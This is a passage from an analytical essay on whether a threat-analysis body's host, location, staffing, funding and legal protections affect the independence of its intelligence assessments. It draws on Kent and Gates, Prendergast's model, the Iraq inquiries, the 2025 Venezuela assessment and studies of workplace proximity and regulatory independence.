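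The American cases show that a reform can remove one cause of failure but leave others. Al-Midhar's name did not reach the watch list in time, but the warning about Abdulmutallab reached NCTC. Sceptics can point out that the government failed both times, while supporters of the reform can answer that the second failure came at a later stage, after analysts had received the information they needed to prevent it.

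The record cannot show how much the structure contributed. Major attacks are rare, and the plots that good analysis helps to stop often stay secret. Governments also tend to change several things at once. The 2004 American law gave NCTC a new host, a new reporting line and a statute, and helped it borrow staff, so nobody can tell how much of any later improvement came from the host.

Betts and Pillar make the strongest case against expecting a new host to make predictions more accurate, but they give less reason to think that the host has no effect on independence. Betts was explaining how honest people misread uncertain evidence, whereas the FAA officials who asked to rewrite the collision report had read its findings and wanted to change them before the public saw them.

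## Whether closeness to political leaders distorts the analysis

The FAA officials who disliked the collision report had to ask the accident board to change it, and the board could refuse. But analysts who want to please their superiors may soften a finding without being asked. American intelligence officers have argued since the 1940s about whether working close to political leaders makes analysts more likely to do this.

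### Kent's warning and Gates's reply

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, helped run the American government's wartime intelligence research. In 1945 his unit of 1,500 people moved to the State Department, which split the researchers among its regional policy bureaus, under the officials who ran them. Kent resigned in 1946 and published his own views in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949).

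Kent feared that analysts who worked for a policy official would adopt the official's "slant" or "line". Jack Davis, a CIA analyst who served under Kent, explains in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* that Kent thought good management could prevent some problems of closeness, such as officials wasting analysts' time on trivial questions. But Kent saw no solution for analysis skewed to fit the wishes and fears of the people in charge.

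Kent also conceded that being too far from policy was the greater danger, because analysts cannot help leaders without knowing what those leaders are trying to decide. He proposed that analysts work in a separate organisation but use every available means to learn what policymakers needed.

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had worked briefly in the same field, thought even this kept analysts too far from political leaders. In a 1949 review, he complained that analysts treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine. He wanted them to tell elected leaders which events the United States could still influence.

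Kent became stricter with experience. He ran the CIA office that wrote national estimates from 1952 to 1967, and he warned a colleague that analysts who went "downtown" would "begin to serve power rather than truth". Davis believes most CIA analysts of the 1960s and 1970s shared this fear. They worked in suburban Virginia, received little guidance and assumed good reports would find readers.

Robert Gates tried to bring analysts closer to policymakers when he ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986. While serving on the White House's national security staff, he had concluded that CIA analysts knew how every government worked except their own. He wanted them "down in the trenches with the policymakers" because he thought their work would otherwise be neither relevant nor timely. Analysts who disliked the idea quoted Sherman Kent against him.

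Gates also quoted Kent, recalling in *The CIA and American Foreign Policy* (1987) his comparison of an overprotected analyst to a medieval knight in so much armour that he was perfectly safe and completely useless. Gates agreed with Kent's 1949 view that analysts needed contact with leaders, but they differed over how well an analyst's judgement would survive it.

Gates wrote that policymakers tried to influence analysts by asking carefully phrased questions, withholding information, broadening or narrowing the issue and, on rare occasions, trying to intimidate them. He relied on analysts' integrity to resist this, and on Congress to notice if they gave in. The CIA sent Congress about 5,000 reports in 1986, and members of both parties read them.

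He also argued that analysts could be biased against the people they served. When Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the Soviet Union was behind international terrorism, analysts set out to prove him wrong. Their early drafts left out well-documented Soviet support for terrorist groups. Keeping those analysts further from Haig would probably not have made them fairer to him.

In The National Interest's *Harold P. Ford and the Integrity of Intelligence*, Paul Pillar wrote that Gates had ordered a paper gathering the evidence that the Soviets were behind the 1981 shooting of Pope John Paul II, but never ordered one making the opposite case. If Pillar is right, the paper's readers would have seen only one side, even if every sentence in it was accurate. A former analyst alleged in the Los Angeles Times' *Has Gates learned his lesson?* that managers had suppressed her office's view of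 Iran because Gates wanted to keep different wording. Gates denied ever distorting intelligence, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that he rebutted 20 specific allegations at his confirmation hearings.

### What studies of distance can show

Stephen Marrin, an intelligence scholar, doubts the usual explanation for keeping analysts at a distance from political leaders. A summary of his 2007 article, reproduced in the blog post *In your own back room?*, attributes the distance to the hierarchical and adversarial way American leaders make national security decisions. He argues that analysts then justify the distance with a "myth" based on an unrealistic picture of how leaders make those decisions.

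Gomez (2023), in *Intelligence and Policymaking*, wants to put analysts inside policy offices and cites Marrin's research in support. According to Gomez, Marrin found that closeness does not necessarily lead analysts to distort their work and that separation does not guarantee objectivity. These findings count against any claim that distance is always necessary or sufficient for objectivity. They do not show that closeness is harmless, because several close units could stay honest even if closeness doubled the risk of distortion.

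Case studies also miss any distortion that nobody noticed. *Synthesizing with Clients*, an article published by the CIA, argues that the fear of closeness seems to have come entirely from analysts, not policymakers. But a minister who receives a convenient assessment has little reason to complain. Gomez cites research from the 1950s by Roger Hilsman, who found that many policy officials did object to closeness, because they thought anyone who considered policy options would pick facts to suit the option they favoured.

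Comparisons between countries can also mislead. LaManna (2011) notes that analysts in Britain work much closer to policymakers than analysts in the United States do. He suggests that the United States keeps them apart because its government is larger, less secretive and less centralised, which gives its politicians more to gain from politicising intelligence. If he is right, a country may keep analysts at a distance because it has a problem with politicisation. A simple comparison could then find more politicisation where analysts are more distant, even if the distance was reducing it.

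### Reporting what a superior expects

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed how staff can slant their reports without being told to. In his model, a worker investigates something the manager cannot observe directly. The firm has no independent record of the truth, so it judges the worker by comparing his report with what the manager has learned separately. This rewards effort, because careful work usually brings the worker closer to the manager's finding. But if the worker can pick up hints about the manager's opinion, he has a reason to report what he thinks the manager believes.

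In a simplified example with invented numbers, an analyst's evidence suggests a 30 per cent chance of an attack, but a remark in the corridor suggests that her superior thinks it is 70 per cent. If she guessed his opinion from her evidence alone, she would typically be wrong by 15 points, compared with 5 points if she used the remark.

To get as close as possible to her superior's opinion, she should weight each clue by the inverse of its squared error. The remark therefore gets a weight of 225 ÷ (225 + 25) = 0.9, and her evidence gets 0.1. She reports 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66 per cent.

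Suppose instead that she works across town and hears only a rumour of her superior's opinion, with a typical error of 45 points. The rumour gets a weight of 225 ÷ (225 + 2,025), or 0.1, and she reports 34 per cent. Her evidence and ambition are the same in both cases, but she shifts further when she is nearby because she knows more exactly what her superior thinks.

This hurts the superior, who already knew his own opinion and needed his subordinate's. Even if he suspects that she is echoing him, he cannot recover her original estimate without knowing what hint she received. He could stop rewarding agreement by giving her the same pay and prospects whatever she reports, but she would then have less reason to work hard at finding evidence. The firm in Prendergast's model therefore has to give up some honesty to get her to put in effort.

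A firm that could check reports against events would not face this choice in the same form. Threat analysts study events that are rare and that their own warnings may prevent, so their superiors often have little except opinion to judge their reports against.

The model also suggests that distance from a leader has a limited effect on the analysis. Everyone can hear a president's view of a foreign enemy on television, so an analyst in a remote office may know it as well as one in the White House. The analyst's independence then depends on whether the president, or somebody who needs the president's favour, controls the analyst's career.

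### A shared tilt

Analysts can also share a mistaken belief without trying to please anyone. Suppose 16 analysts estimate the chance of an attack, each with a typical error of 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so averaging them will cancel much of the error. The typical error of the average will be 20 ÷ √16, or 5 percentage points.

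If all 16 analysts also lean 10 points in the same direction, their average leans 10 points too. The root-mean-square error, which combines the random error with the shared lean, is √(5² + 10²), or about 11 points. Hiring more analysts with the same lean barely reduces the total error. With 400 of them, the random error falls to 1 point, but the total is still about 10.

Adding analysts who do not share the tilt helps more. Four of them, each as fallible as the original 16, would have an average error of 10 points, slightly less than the original group's. If eight such outsiders replaced half of the 16, the error would fall to about 7. A manager could not find the tilt by looking for disagreement, though, because the original estimates would be just as widely scattered without it.

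Davis's *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* describes a real case that Kent gave in lectures after he retired. In September 1962, American analysts judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba, partly because it had never stationed such weapons outside its borders, but the missiles were already on their way. The government's leading experts on the Soviet Union had reasoned the same way, so neither group gave the other a reason to reconsider what Kent called a "Siamese twin" estimate.

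John McCone, the head of the CIA, suspected that the missiles were coming, but he was away when the analysts finished the estimate. Kent thought that even if McCone had been in Washington, his intuition would not have persuaded the intelligence agencies or most of the president's advisers.

In the same lectures, Kent said that leaders often ignored warnings because they hardly knew the analysts giving them and knew that analysts tended to warn too often. He wanted the two groups to talk more. If a body both warns of attacks and judges an enemy's intentions, moving it closer to ministers will therefore make them less likely to ignore its warnings but may distort its analysis. Moving it further away will reduce that distortion but may leave its warnings unheeded.

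### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In the autumn of 2002, the American and British governments argued publicly for confronting Iraq over its weapons. After they invaded in March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. Three analytic bodies with different hosts had assessed Iraq's weapons before the invasion.

| Body | Host in 2002 | Judgement on nuclear weapons | Judgement on chemical and biological weapons |
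|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Intelligence Committee, UK | Cabinet Office | Iraq was pursuing a programme | Iraq had a usable capability |
| National Intelligence Council, US | Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA | Iraq was rebuilding its programme | Iraq had the weapons |
| Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), US | State Department | The evidence did not make a compelling case | Did not dissent from the majority |

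Closeness to policy was probably not the main cause of error. INR did best of the three even though it belonged to a policy department, but it was right on only one of the two questions. It did better than the CIA, which Gates had called the only American intelligence agency independent of any such department.

#### The British inquiries

The Butler Review of 2004 found no evidence that anyone had deliberately distorted the intelligence, or that policy officials on the Joint Intelligence Committee had pulled its assessments towards their departments' views. It was more critical of the dossier that Tony Blair's government published in September 2002. The committee had taken responsibility for the text, which pushed its judgements to the "outer limits" of the evidence and left out warnings that the evidence was thin. According to the review, helping to make the government's public case had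 strained the committee's neutrality.

Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, also found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. But Blair's foreword said the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, and Chilcot concluded that the committee should have told him the intelligence had not established this. Chilcot also found that neither the committee nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons. This resembles Kent's account of Cuba more than it resembles pressure from political leaders.

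#### The American inquiries

The American estimate of October 2002 had a similar fault. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the evidence did not support most of its main judgements. The committee blamed "group think" and found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb called the agencies "dead wrong". The analysts it interviewed denied changing any judgement because of political pressure, but the commission thought they had worked in a climate that discouraged doubt.

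Several Democrats on the Senate committee rejected its conclusion about pressure. They cited the CIA's ombudsman, who had told the committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Pillar, who coordinated the intelligence agencies' joint assessments of the Middle East at the time, also believed that analysts had felt strong pressure in one direction.

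The inquiries and their critics were partly using different tests. The commission asked whether anyone had made an analyst change a judgement, and the analyst in Prendergast's model could truthfully answer no. Critics looked at the pattern of officials' questions. If officials query every report that Iraq has no ties to al-Qaeda and accept every report that it does, analysts will learn that reporting no ties brings them more work.

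Some questioning by leaders is legitimate, even when it is persistent. Davis (2003) argued that leaders who must answer for going to war are entitled to test the judgements they rely on. He also observed in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, written during the dispute over Iraq and al-Qaeda, that analysts found it hard to tell sound criticism of their methods from politically motivated complaints.

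Policymakers tried to control analysis more directly on other subjects. According to War on the Rocks, Betts described how they tried to remove two analysts whose assessments of Cuba and Syria did not fit the administration's views: the national intelligence officer for Latin America and a biological weapons expert in INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau. Carl Ford, who had headed INR, told senators in 2005 that John Bolton, a senior official in the department, had berated the expert and wanted him moved. Ford stopped this pressure from within INR's host department by backing his analyst, who kept his job.

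#### Why INR dissented

The dispute over Iraq's nuclear programme was largely about a purchase of aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's specialists thought they were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets, and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) accepted their view. INR also called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious.

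The American Interest's *It's Complicated* (2013) offers a reason why such dissent is possible. American analysts report to different cabinet secretaries and examine problems with their own departments' needs in mind, so at least two groups study any important issue. In terms of the earlier calculation, INR supplied a few analysts who did not share the tilt. But INR shared the wider belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so having a different host only partly protected it.

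Dissent may have been easier for INR because the State Department was less eager for war than the Defense Department was. But by February 2003 INR's view no longer suited its Secretary, Colin Powell, who cited the aluminium tubes in his speech to the United Nations. INR had kept its judgement, but it could not decide what its department said publicly.

Its dissent also had little effect on the public debate. According to Betts, as reported in War on the Rocks, senior officials released claims about Iraq's weapons without mentioning dissenting views, and then stopped the agencies from voicing them. In another case, the Defense Department set up its own analytic effort. This gives some support to Gates, since leaders who find the official analysts distant or unhelpful can create other groups that work more closely with them.

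#### Rovner's explanation

The political scientist Joshua Rovner complained in an interview (SMU, *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*) that people use the word "politicisation" without defining it. His book *Fixing the Facts* (2011) attributes the pressure on intelligence agencies over Iraq to leaders' need for public support. A leader who has not committed himself publicly can ignore unwelcome intelligence. Once he has committed himself and faces serious opposition at home, he needs the agencies to back his case, because the public thinks they know things that others do not.

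Rovner's argument fits the timing. Early in 2002 the two governments could make plans without much help from their analysts, but by September they were trying to persuade Congress, Parliament and a doubtful public. The argument also explains why similar problems appeared in London and Washington, even though the analysts worked at different distances from political leaders.

Closeness to political leaders explains less about why the analysts were wrong about Iraq's weapons in the first place. French and German intelligence also suspected that Iraq had kept some banned weapons, even though their governments opposed the war. The belief probably came from Iraq's past deceptions and a shortage of good sources. The political campaign for war seems to have had more effect on how certain the British and American governments sounded, and on how little anybody wanted to reopen the question.

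### The Venezuela assessment of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to deport Venezuelans whom his administration accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. He claimed that the gang was working with the government of Nicolás Maduro. But the National Intelligence Council judged in an April assessment that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States.

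The FBI partly dissented. It thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate and had used them as proxies. The council included this view alongside the majority's.

Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, had asked the analysts to reconsider the assessment before they finished it. The New York Times later published emails in which he called for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the assessment against Gabbard or the President. The analysts kept their main conclusion. In May, Gabbard's office released the assessment in response to an open records request. Two Democratic lawmakers had supported the request by asking Gabbard to declassify the assessment.

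About a week later Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. She also moved the council from the CIA's offices to her own. Her office told reporters that the two had opposed Trump but gave no examples, according to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*.

#### The administration's account

Gabbard's office said she was working with Trump "to end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community". On this account, career officials who wanted to obstruct an elected president had politicised intelligence, and removing them made the analysis more neutral. According to The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials*, Fox News linked Collins to Michael Morell, a former CIA deputy director who had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that the discovery of Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian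 operation.

That August, Gabbard expanded on the argument in interviews quoted in ODNI's *ICYMI* (2025). She said that some officials believed their own views mattered more than those of elected leaders. She also accused senior officials under President Obama of manufacturing the intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election for political purposes. The assessment's principal author denies that anyone above him influenced its findings on Russia.

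Analysts can resist a president for political reasons, and Haig's critics at the CIA seem to have done something similar. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, the ombudsman who examined complaints of politicisation for the intelligence agencies, told Congress that some analysts had been reluctant to put forward their work on Chinese interference in American elections because they disagreed with Trump's policies towards China. But neither case shows that Collins or Langan-Riekhof resisted for political reasons.

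#### The critics' account

Critics think Gabbard punished the two for an honest judgement. In *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence*, Tompkins (2025) quotes former senior officials who said the council had refused "a nakedly political request" and that this "cost them their jobs", but he takes no position on who is right.

Collins and Langan-Riekhof had each worked in intelligence for more than 25 years, under presidents of both parties. International Business Times reports that Langan-Riekhof became head of the council's long-range forecasting group in 2019, during Trump's first term. New administrations often replace senior officials, as AP points out, so the dismissals were remarkable only because of the stated reason and the timing.

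Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was more worried about the people who remained. He said that without evidence to justify the dismissals, they could only conclude that their jobs depended on supporting the President's agenda. This is how Prendergast's model works. Kent's request did not change the main finding on Venezuela, but every other analyst could see from the dismissals what the DNI's office wanted and what might happen to those who disagreed. Any distortion the dismissals cause will be in later assessments.

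An exchange over Iran the following month shows how hard it is to judge such effects from outside. In March the agencies had assessed that Iran was not trying to build a nuclear weapon. Trump rejected this in June, and Gabbard then said that the press had taken the assessment out of context and that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months. Both statements could be true, since a country may be able to build a weapon and decide not to. But Gabbard's statement moved public attention from Iran's intentions, on which the analysts had contradicted Trump, to its capability, on which they had not.

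#### Evidence that would decide between them

The drafts of the Venezuela assessment would be the most useful evidence for judging Kent's request. If he pointed to a source the analysts had missed or a flaw in their reasoning, his request was ordinary criticism, whatever else he hoped to gain. The published emails are damaging because they include a political reason for the changes, but the full correspondence might show that he had analytic reasons too.

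To support its charge, the administration needs evidence from the two officials' work, such as a series of assessments in which they left out good sources, broke the agencies' standards or overruled analysts, always to Trump's disadvantage. A link to Morell doesn't show that they did any of this. If personnel records showed that Gabbard had planned before April to replace the pair, that would weaken the critics' claim that they lost their jobs because of the assessment.

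It would also help to know how she treated people whose work pleased the President. If officials who broke the same standards in his favour kept their posts, the standards were probably not the reason for the dismissals. Whether the assessment was correct matters less, because analysts can be right or wrong whether or not they are biased.

Tompkins points out that even these records would not reveal a report that, for political reasons, nobody drafted or approved. A confidential survey of the council's analysts, repeated over several years, could at least show whether more of them were avoiding certain subjects.

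The public evidence supports the critics' account better than Gabbard's. The emails show a request with a political aim, and Gabbard's office has given no example of the two officials' alleged opposition to Trump. But the reason for the dismissals is still an inference from their timing. Zulauf's *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* explains that the intelligence agencies have an ombudsperson with a legal duty to examine such complaints. However, the DNI appoints the ombudsperson, who would have to investigate the DNI's own decision. The congressional intelligence committees are better placed to obtain the drafts because Gabbard could not dismiss their members.

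## Whether location, staffing, money or control of publication matters most

In one week of May 2025, Gabbard dismissed the National Intelligence Council's two leaders and moved the council out of the CIA's premises. If its judgements later change, the cause could be the new leaders, the new location or both. Most hosts hold several powers, so it is hard to tell whether location itself matters. Research on ordinary workplaces can help show whether it does, because colleagues in neighbouring offices often have no authority over each other.

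### What distance does to colleagues

In the late 1970s Thomas Allen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that engineers talked about technical matters far less often when they sat farther apart. Even basic conversations were less likely when people were 10 metres apart, according to Physics World's *Research collaboration boosted by sharing workspace*. Matthew Claudel and colleagues later examined 40,358 papers and 2,350 patents that MIT researchers produced between 2004 and 2014, and found that location mattered more than department in who worked together.

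These studies cannot easily separate cause from effect, because engineers who need to talk may ask for neighbouring offices, and managers usually put related teams together. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) examines a case in which scientists had little choice of neighbour. France banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its cancer risks, and the Jussieu university campus in Paris contained a great deal of it. From 1997 a separate public body organised the removal, which forced laboratories to move in five waves over 17 years. They often had to move at short notice and had little say over their new location.

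Catalini used 39,527 papers from 1980 to 2010 to see which laboratories were working together, and matched the laboratories to their buildings. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories in the same building and separated 248. He compared each pair's record before and after its move, using the other pairs to allow for campus-wide trends.

In an average year, only 0.4 per cent of pairs published a paper together. Moving into the same building raised a pair's chance of doing so by about 1.5 percentage points, which Catalini describes as making collaboration 3.5 times more likely. The increase took at least two years to appear. Pairs had not begun working together more before becoming neighbours, so they probably had not arranged their moves to be near favoured partners.

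Separation had no significant effect on whether two laboratories worked together. Catalini argues that proximity mainly helps people discover who has something useful to offer, and they still know this after moving apart. But separation did affect the laboratories' interests, as measured by the literature they cited outside their joint papers. Neighbouring laboratories' citations grew more alike over several years, while those of separated laboratories diverged.

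While laboratories were away from their original buildings, however, a smaller share of their work on campus involved other laboratories. They gained some collaboration with new neighbours but lost more with laboratories elsewhere on the campus.

### Why joint papers do not measure independence

If a joint terrorism centre moves next to a team of investigators, and two years later its analysts are citing the same reports as the investigators, the analysts may have discovered valuable files. They may also have stopped reading the police and foreign reports that the investigators ignore. Catalini's measure of similarity would rise in both cases, but only the first is an improvement.

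Measuring independence requires cases in which the host wanted one answer and the evidence pointed to another. The Jussieu study has no such cases, because neighbouring scientists could not edit a laboratory's papers or delay their publication. The scientists also worked without the secrecy rules that can stop an analyst from discussing a file with someone at the next desk.

The finding about reading habits still matters for the house view, because the laboratories grew more alike even though neither laboratory in a pair was in charge of the other. Sharing a location may therefore be enough to draw a centre's interests towards its host's. If threat analysts behave like these scientists, a centre that left its host would keep its useful contacts for a while, and its outlook would slowly become more distinct from the host's. A centre staffed by secondees on two-year postings might lose those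 contacts sooner, because the people who had made them would leave.

### TTIC's move out of CIA headquarters

The Bush administration planned a move that came close to testing the effect of location alone. The Terrorist Threat Integration Center (TTIC) opened at CIA headquarters in May 2003 with just over 50 officers from several departments. According to the White House's *Strengthening Intelligence to Better Protect America* (2003), it would grow to between 250 and 300 government employees and move to a building away from both CIA and FBI headquarters. The FBI's Counterterrorism Division and the CIA's Counterterrorist Center would move there too, but their operational staff would keep their existing chains of command. The CIA's *Terrorist Threat Integration Center Begins Operations* (2003) gave May 2004 as the date for TTIC's move.

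The White House expected the shared building to speed up work on compatible computer systems, give officials access to larger databases and increase contact between the agencies. It also hoped to save money by removing duplicated facilities. Because the two counterterrorism units would move too, TTIC would keep daily contact with the people who know the sources, which a body usually loses when it leaves its host.

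Moving to a new building could do less to improve access to information. The 26 networks that Brennan's staff had to use belonged to different agencies, and each agency could still decide what outsiders were allowed to search. Leaving the CIA's compound did not end the competition for experienced analysts either, and the CIA was still fighting TTIC's successor over them in 2006.

No published study appears to compare TTIC's assessments before and after it moved, and such a study would be hard to interpret. Bush replaced TTIC with NCTC three months after the planned date of the move, while politicians were still disputing who should control the centre, and Congress soon changed NCTC's legal basis and leadership. Any improvement in 2005 could have come from these changes, the larger staff or the new building.

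### The National Intelligence Council's move in 2025

The National Intelligence Council already answered to the DNI when it worked on the CIA's premises. Gabbard moved it to ODNI buildings, along with the staff who prepare the President's Daily Brief, a summary of the most important intelligence. In *Gabbard moves presidential daily intelligence brief staff from CIA to ODNI* (Singman, 2025), a senior intelligence source said the DNI had "always controlled" the brief and was only moving it physically. Another official said having both groups closer would give Gabbard "less lag time and faster responsiveness".

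AP reported that the move would give the director more direct control over the brief. This is compatible with the officials' account, since a director who already has authority over a document can use that authority more often when its writers work nearby. ODNI listed greater "oversight", savings and better integration among the benefits of bringing its main intelligence work under one roof.

The clearest drawback was that ODNI, as AP noted, would have to move or re-create much of the physical infrastructure and staffing that the CIA had supplied for the daily brief. The CIA also stopped co-writing the council's assessments that year, but the quarrel over security clearances or the change of leaders could explain that just as well as the move.

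The events before the move show more about how much location matters. When Joe Kent asked for changes to the Venezuela assessment, the council was still at the CIA, in a different building from the DNI's staff. Being in a separate building did not prevent his request or protect the two officials' jobs.

### A secondee's two employers

An analyst on a two-year posting in a thirty-year career may receive two annual reviews from the host and 28 from her home organisation. Even if the home organisation takes the host's reviews seriously, its own managers will decide most of her promotions. Under Prendergast's model, she would pay more attention to their opinions than to the host's.

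Secondment can protect a joint body from its host. A police secondee at a centre inside an intelligence service can say that the service has misjudged a threat, and her own force may respect her for it when she returns. It would be harder for her to write that the police had ignored a warning. A permanent officer of the service would find it harder to criticise the service than the police. A centre with both kinds of staff is therefore more likely to produce criticism of every member, provided that both can get their views into the text.

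Secondment also affects which analysts a shared body gets. A manager who lends his best analyst loses her work for two years and gets little credit for what she does elsewhere, so he has reason to send someone he can spare. The analyst may not want to go either, because she could be forgotten when a senior post opens at home. The American joint duty rule, which ties promotion to outside service, addresses this worry but does not prevent her manager from choosing a weaker candidate.

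Performance reviews by the head of the joint body, which the 9/11 Commission wanted for NCTC, make seconded analysts less dependent on their home organisations only if those organisations must take the reviews into account. Giving the head a say over early recall would also help. Permanent analysts cannot be recalled, but somebody has to pay them, and their careers depend on whoever runs the centre. Belgium's CUTA avoids part of this difficulty because it employs its own analysts and does not belong to a host, though the analysts still depend on CUTA's management.

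### Federal money and state hosts

The federal government helps pay for American fusion centres but does not host them. States and cities own these centres, where police and other public agencies collect and exchange information about threats. The Department of Homeland Security gave them grants and sent its own officers to work there, partly to obtain information about terrorism from local police.

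In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee on investigations published a study that sharply criticised the arrangement. Its staff had reviewed more than 600 unclassified reports that DHS officers drafted over about a year from information gathered at the centres. The subcommittee called the reporting "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely", and found most of it had nothing to do with terrorism. DHS reviewers had cancelled nearly a third of the drafts, often because they contained nothing useful or might have violated civil liberties protections. One centre had written about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, according to Security Magazine's *Senate report investigates costly DHS fusion centers*.

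The subcommittee also found that many centres had not made counterterrorism an explicit priority and that some had shifted towards ordinary crime and public safety. Their hosts would probably want this shift. A state police chief deals with drug gangs and burglaries every week and may never see a terrorist plot, so the change made the centre more useful to the chief, even if it was no longer doing the work Congress thought it was funding.

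DHS funded the centres but was poorly placed to use that funding as leverage. Government estimates of federal spending on the centres ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion. A department that does not know how much it has given a centre can hardly threaten to withhold funding if the centre neglects terrorism. The hosts' control of the daily work seems to have mattered more than the grants.

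Some of the blame for the poor reports belongs to DHS rather than the hosts. DHS required only a week of training before it sent its officers to report from the centres, and the subcommittee found that those who repeatedly wrote useless reports faced no penalty. These officers were on the federal payroll, so DHS could have trained them better or reviewed their work more strictly wherever they worked.

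DHS replied that the study was outdated and inaccurate, and that it focused on written reports while ignoring how local governments benefited from working with federal intelligence officials. The subcommittee's parent committee also rejected the study. Dansky (2012), of the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes the committee's statement that the centres had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases".

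The department's objection is partly fair, because reports sent to Washington show little of what a centre did for the local police. But it does not answer the criticism of the reports themselves. The subcommittee also had no similar group of federally hosted centres to compare with these, so its findings are consistent with the idea that joint bodies gradually adopt their hosts' priorities, but do not show how much less this would have happened under a different host.

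### How well legal protection works

Regulators face some of the same pressures as threat analysts, and there are enough of them for a statistical comparison. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop studied 87 regulatory agencies in 17 Western European countries, in fields such as energy, food safety and financial markets. They scored each agency's legal independence using its rules on matters such as the head's term, the grounds for dismissal and control of the budget.

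Hanretty and Koop could not observe ministers putting pressure on regulators, so they inferred each agency's actual independence from turnover among its heads, using data on 321 heads across all the agencies. One measure was the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of agency head. The other was the overall turnover rate, calculated as one divided by the average tenure in years, so an agency whose heads lasted five years on average would score 0.2. They combined the two measures and treated lower turnover as a sign of greater independence.

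Agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in legal protection, a typical difference between agencies in the study, raised actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect. Agencies were also more independent where more political parties or institutions had to agree before a government could act.

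Their example of the Greek financial regulator shows that a statute may have limited power. A new statute alone would close only part of the gap in independence between the Greek regulator and its German counterpart. To close all of it, Greece would have to give the regulator the third-strongest legal protection in the sample and also become as law-abiding as Norway.

The finding depends on several assumptions. Regulators may keep their jobs for years because they always do what ministers want. Hanretty and Koop found no sign of this in the biographies of the longest-serving heads, but biographies cannot rule it out. When they counted changes of head within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six, the effect of legal protection fell just short of statistical significance. Before they allowed for differences between countries, legal and actual independence were almost uncorrelated.

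Ministers can also change an agency's direction without breaking its statute. In 2000 the British government declined to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, which enforced competition law. Some observers thought this was because he had refused to open politically inspired inquiries, while others thought he was not good enough at the job. A head who hopes for a second term has reason to avoid such disputes, so a single long term may protect independence better than a short, renewable one.

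In the study, rules on an agency's funding and staffing were only loosely related to its other legal protections. A government may therefore give the head of an agency a secure term while keeping tight control of the agency's budget. *The independence of regulatory authorities* makes the broader point that statutes shape but do not fully determine an agency's autonomy.

Legal protection is probably harder to enforce for threat-analysis bodies than for regulators. A regulator's decision to fine a company is public, and the company can challenge it in court. If a host removes a paragraph from a secret assessment, the people who would object may never learn that the paragraph existed. Hanretty and Koop's measures would also miss this kind of interference unless the head of the body resigned or lost the job over it.

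### Analytic standards, complaints and dissent

American law is meant to protect the analysis done inside agencies, as well as the agencies' leaders. The 2004 intelligence law required the Director of National Intelligence to assign someone to check that finished assessments were timely, objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources.

A 2007 directive set common standards for the agencies. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. They must also consider other explanations and say how a judgement differs from earlier ones. These rules apply whether analysts work in a CIA building, at NCTC or in a policy department, so they do not depend on an ideal host.

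The agencies applied the standards in the estimate of Iran's nuclear programme that they released in December 2007. They judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, which was unwelcome to a President who was pressing for tougher action against Iran. The published text defined its terms for probability and confidence, and included a table comparing the new judgements with those of 2005 so readers could see what had changed.

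A host can use the same standards to reject unwelcome work. Gabbard's team used them to reject ODNI's long-range forecast in 2025, and outsiders cannot check its reasons without seeing the draft. Standards protect analysts better when the person applying them does not answer to the host.

The ombudsman who hears analysts' complaints has produced unwelcome findings. As ombudsman, Zulauf found that some analysts were reluctant to report on China, and that concern about policymakers' reactions had delayed, distorted or obstructed some analysis of foreign interference in elections, including work on Russia. The ombudsman can investigate and make recommendations, but cannot order a Director of National Intelligence to restore a deleted judgement.

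Recorded dissent gives analysts another way to be heard. In March 2021 the DNI's office released an assessment of foreign threats to the 2020 election, in which most of the agencies judged that China had not tried to change the result. The national intelligence officer for cyber disagreed, because he thought China had taken at least some steps against Trump's re-election. The assessment set out his reasons, so readers could judge the disagreement for themselves. It isn't clear whether Zulauf's inquiry affected the text.

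A dissenting footnote cannot help if all the authors share the same mistaken belief, and it will not appear if a junior analyst disagrees but her own agency refuses to support her. The procedure works best when an organisation with its own information and leadership is willing to record a different view under its own name, as INR was over Iraq's nuclear programme.

### Who can stop an assessment from being seen

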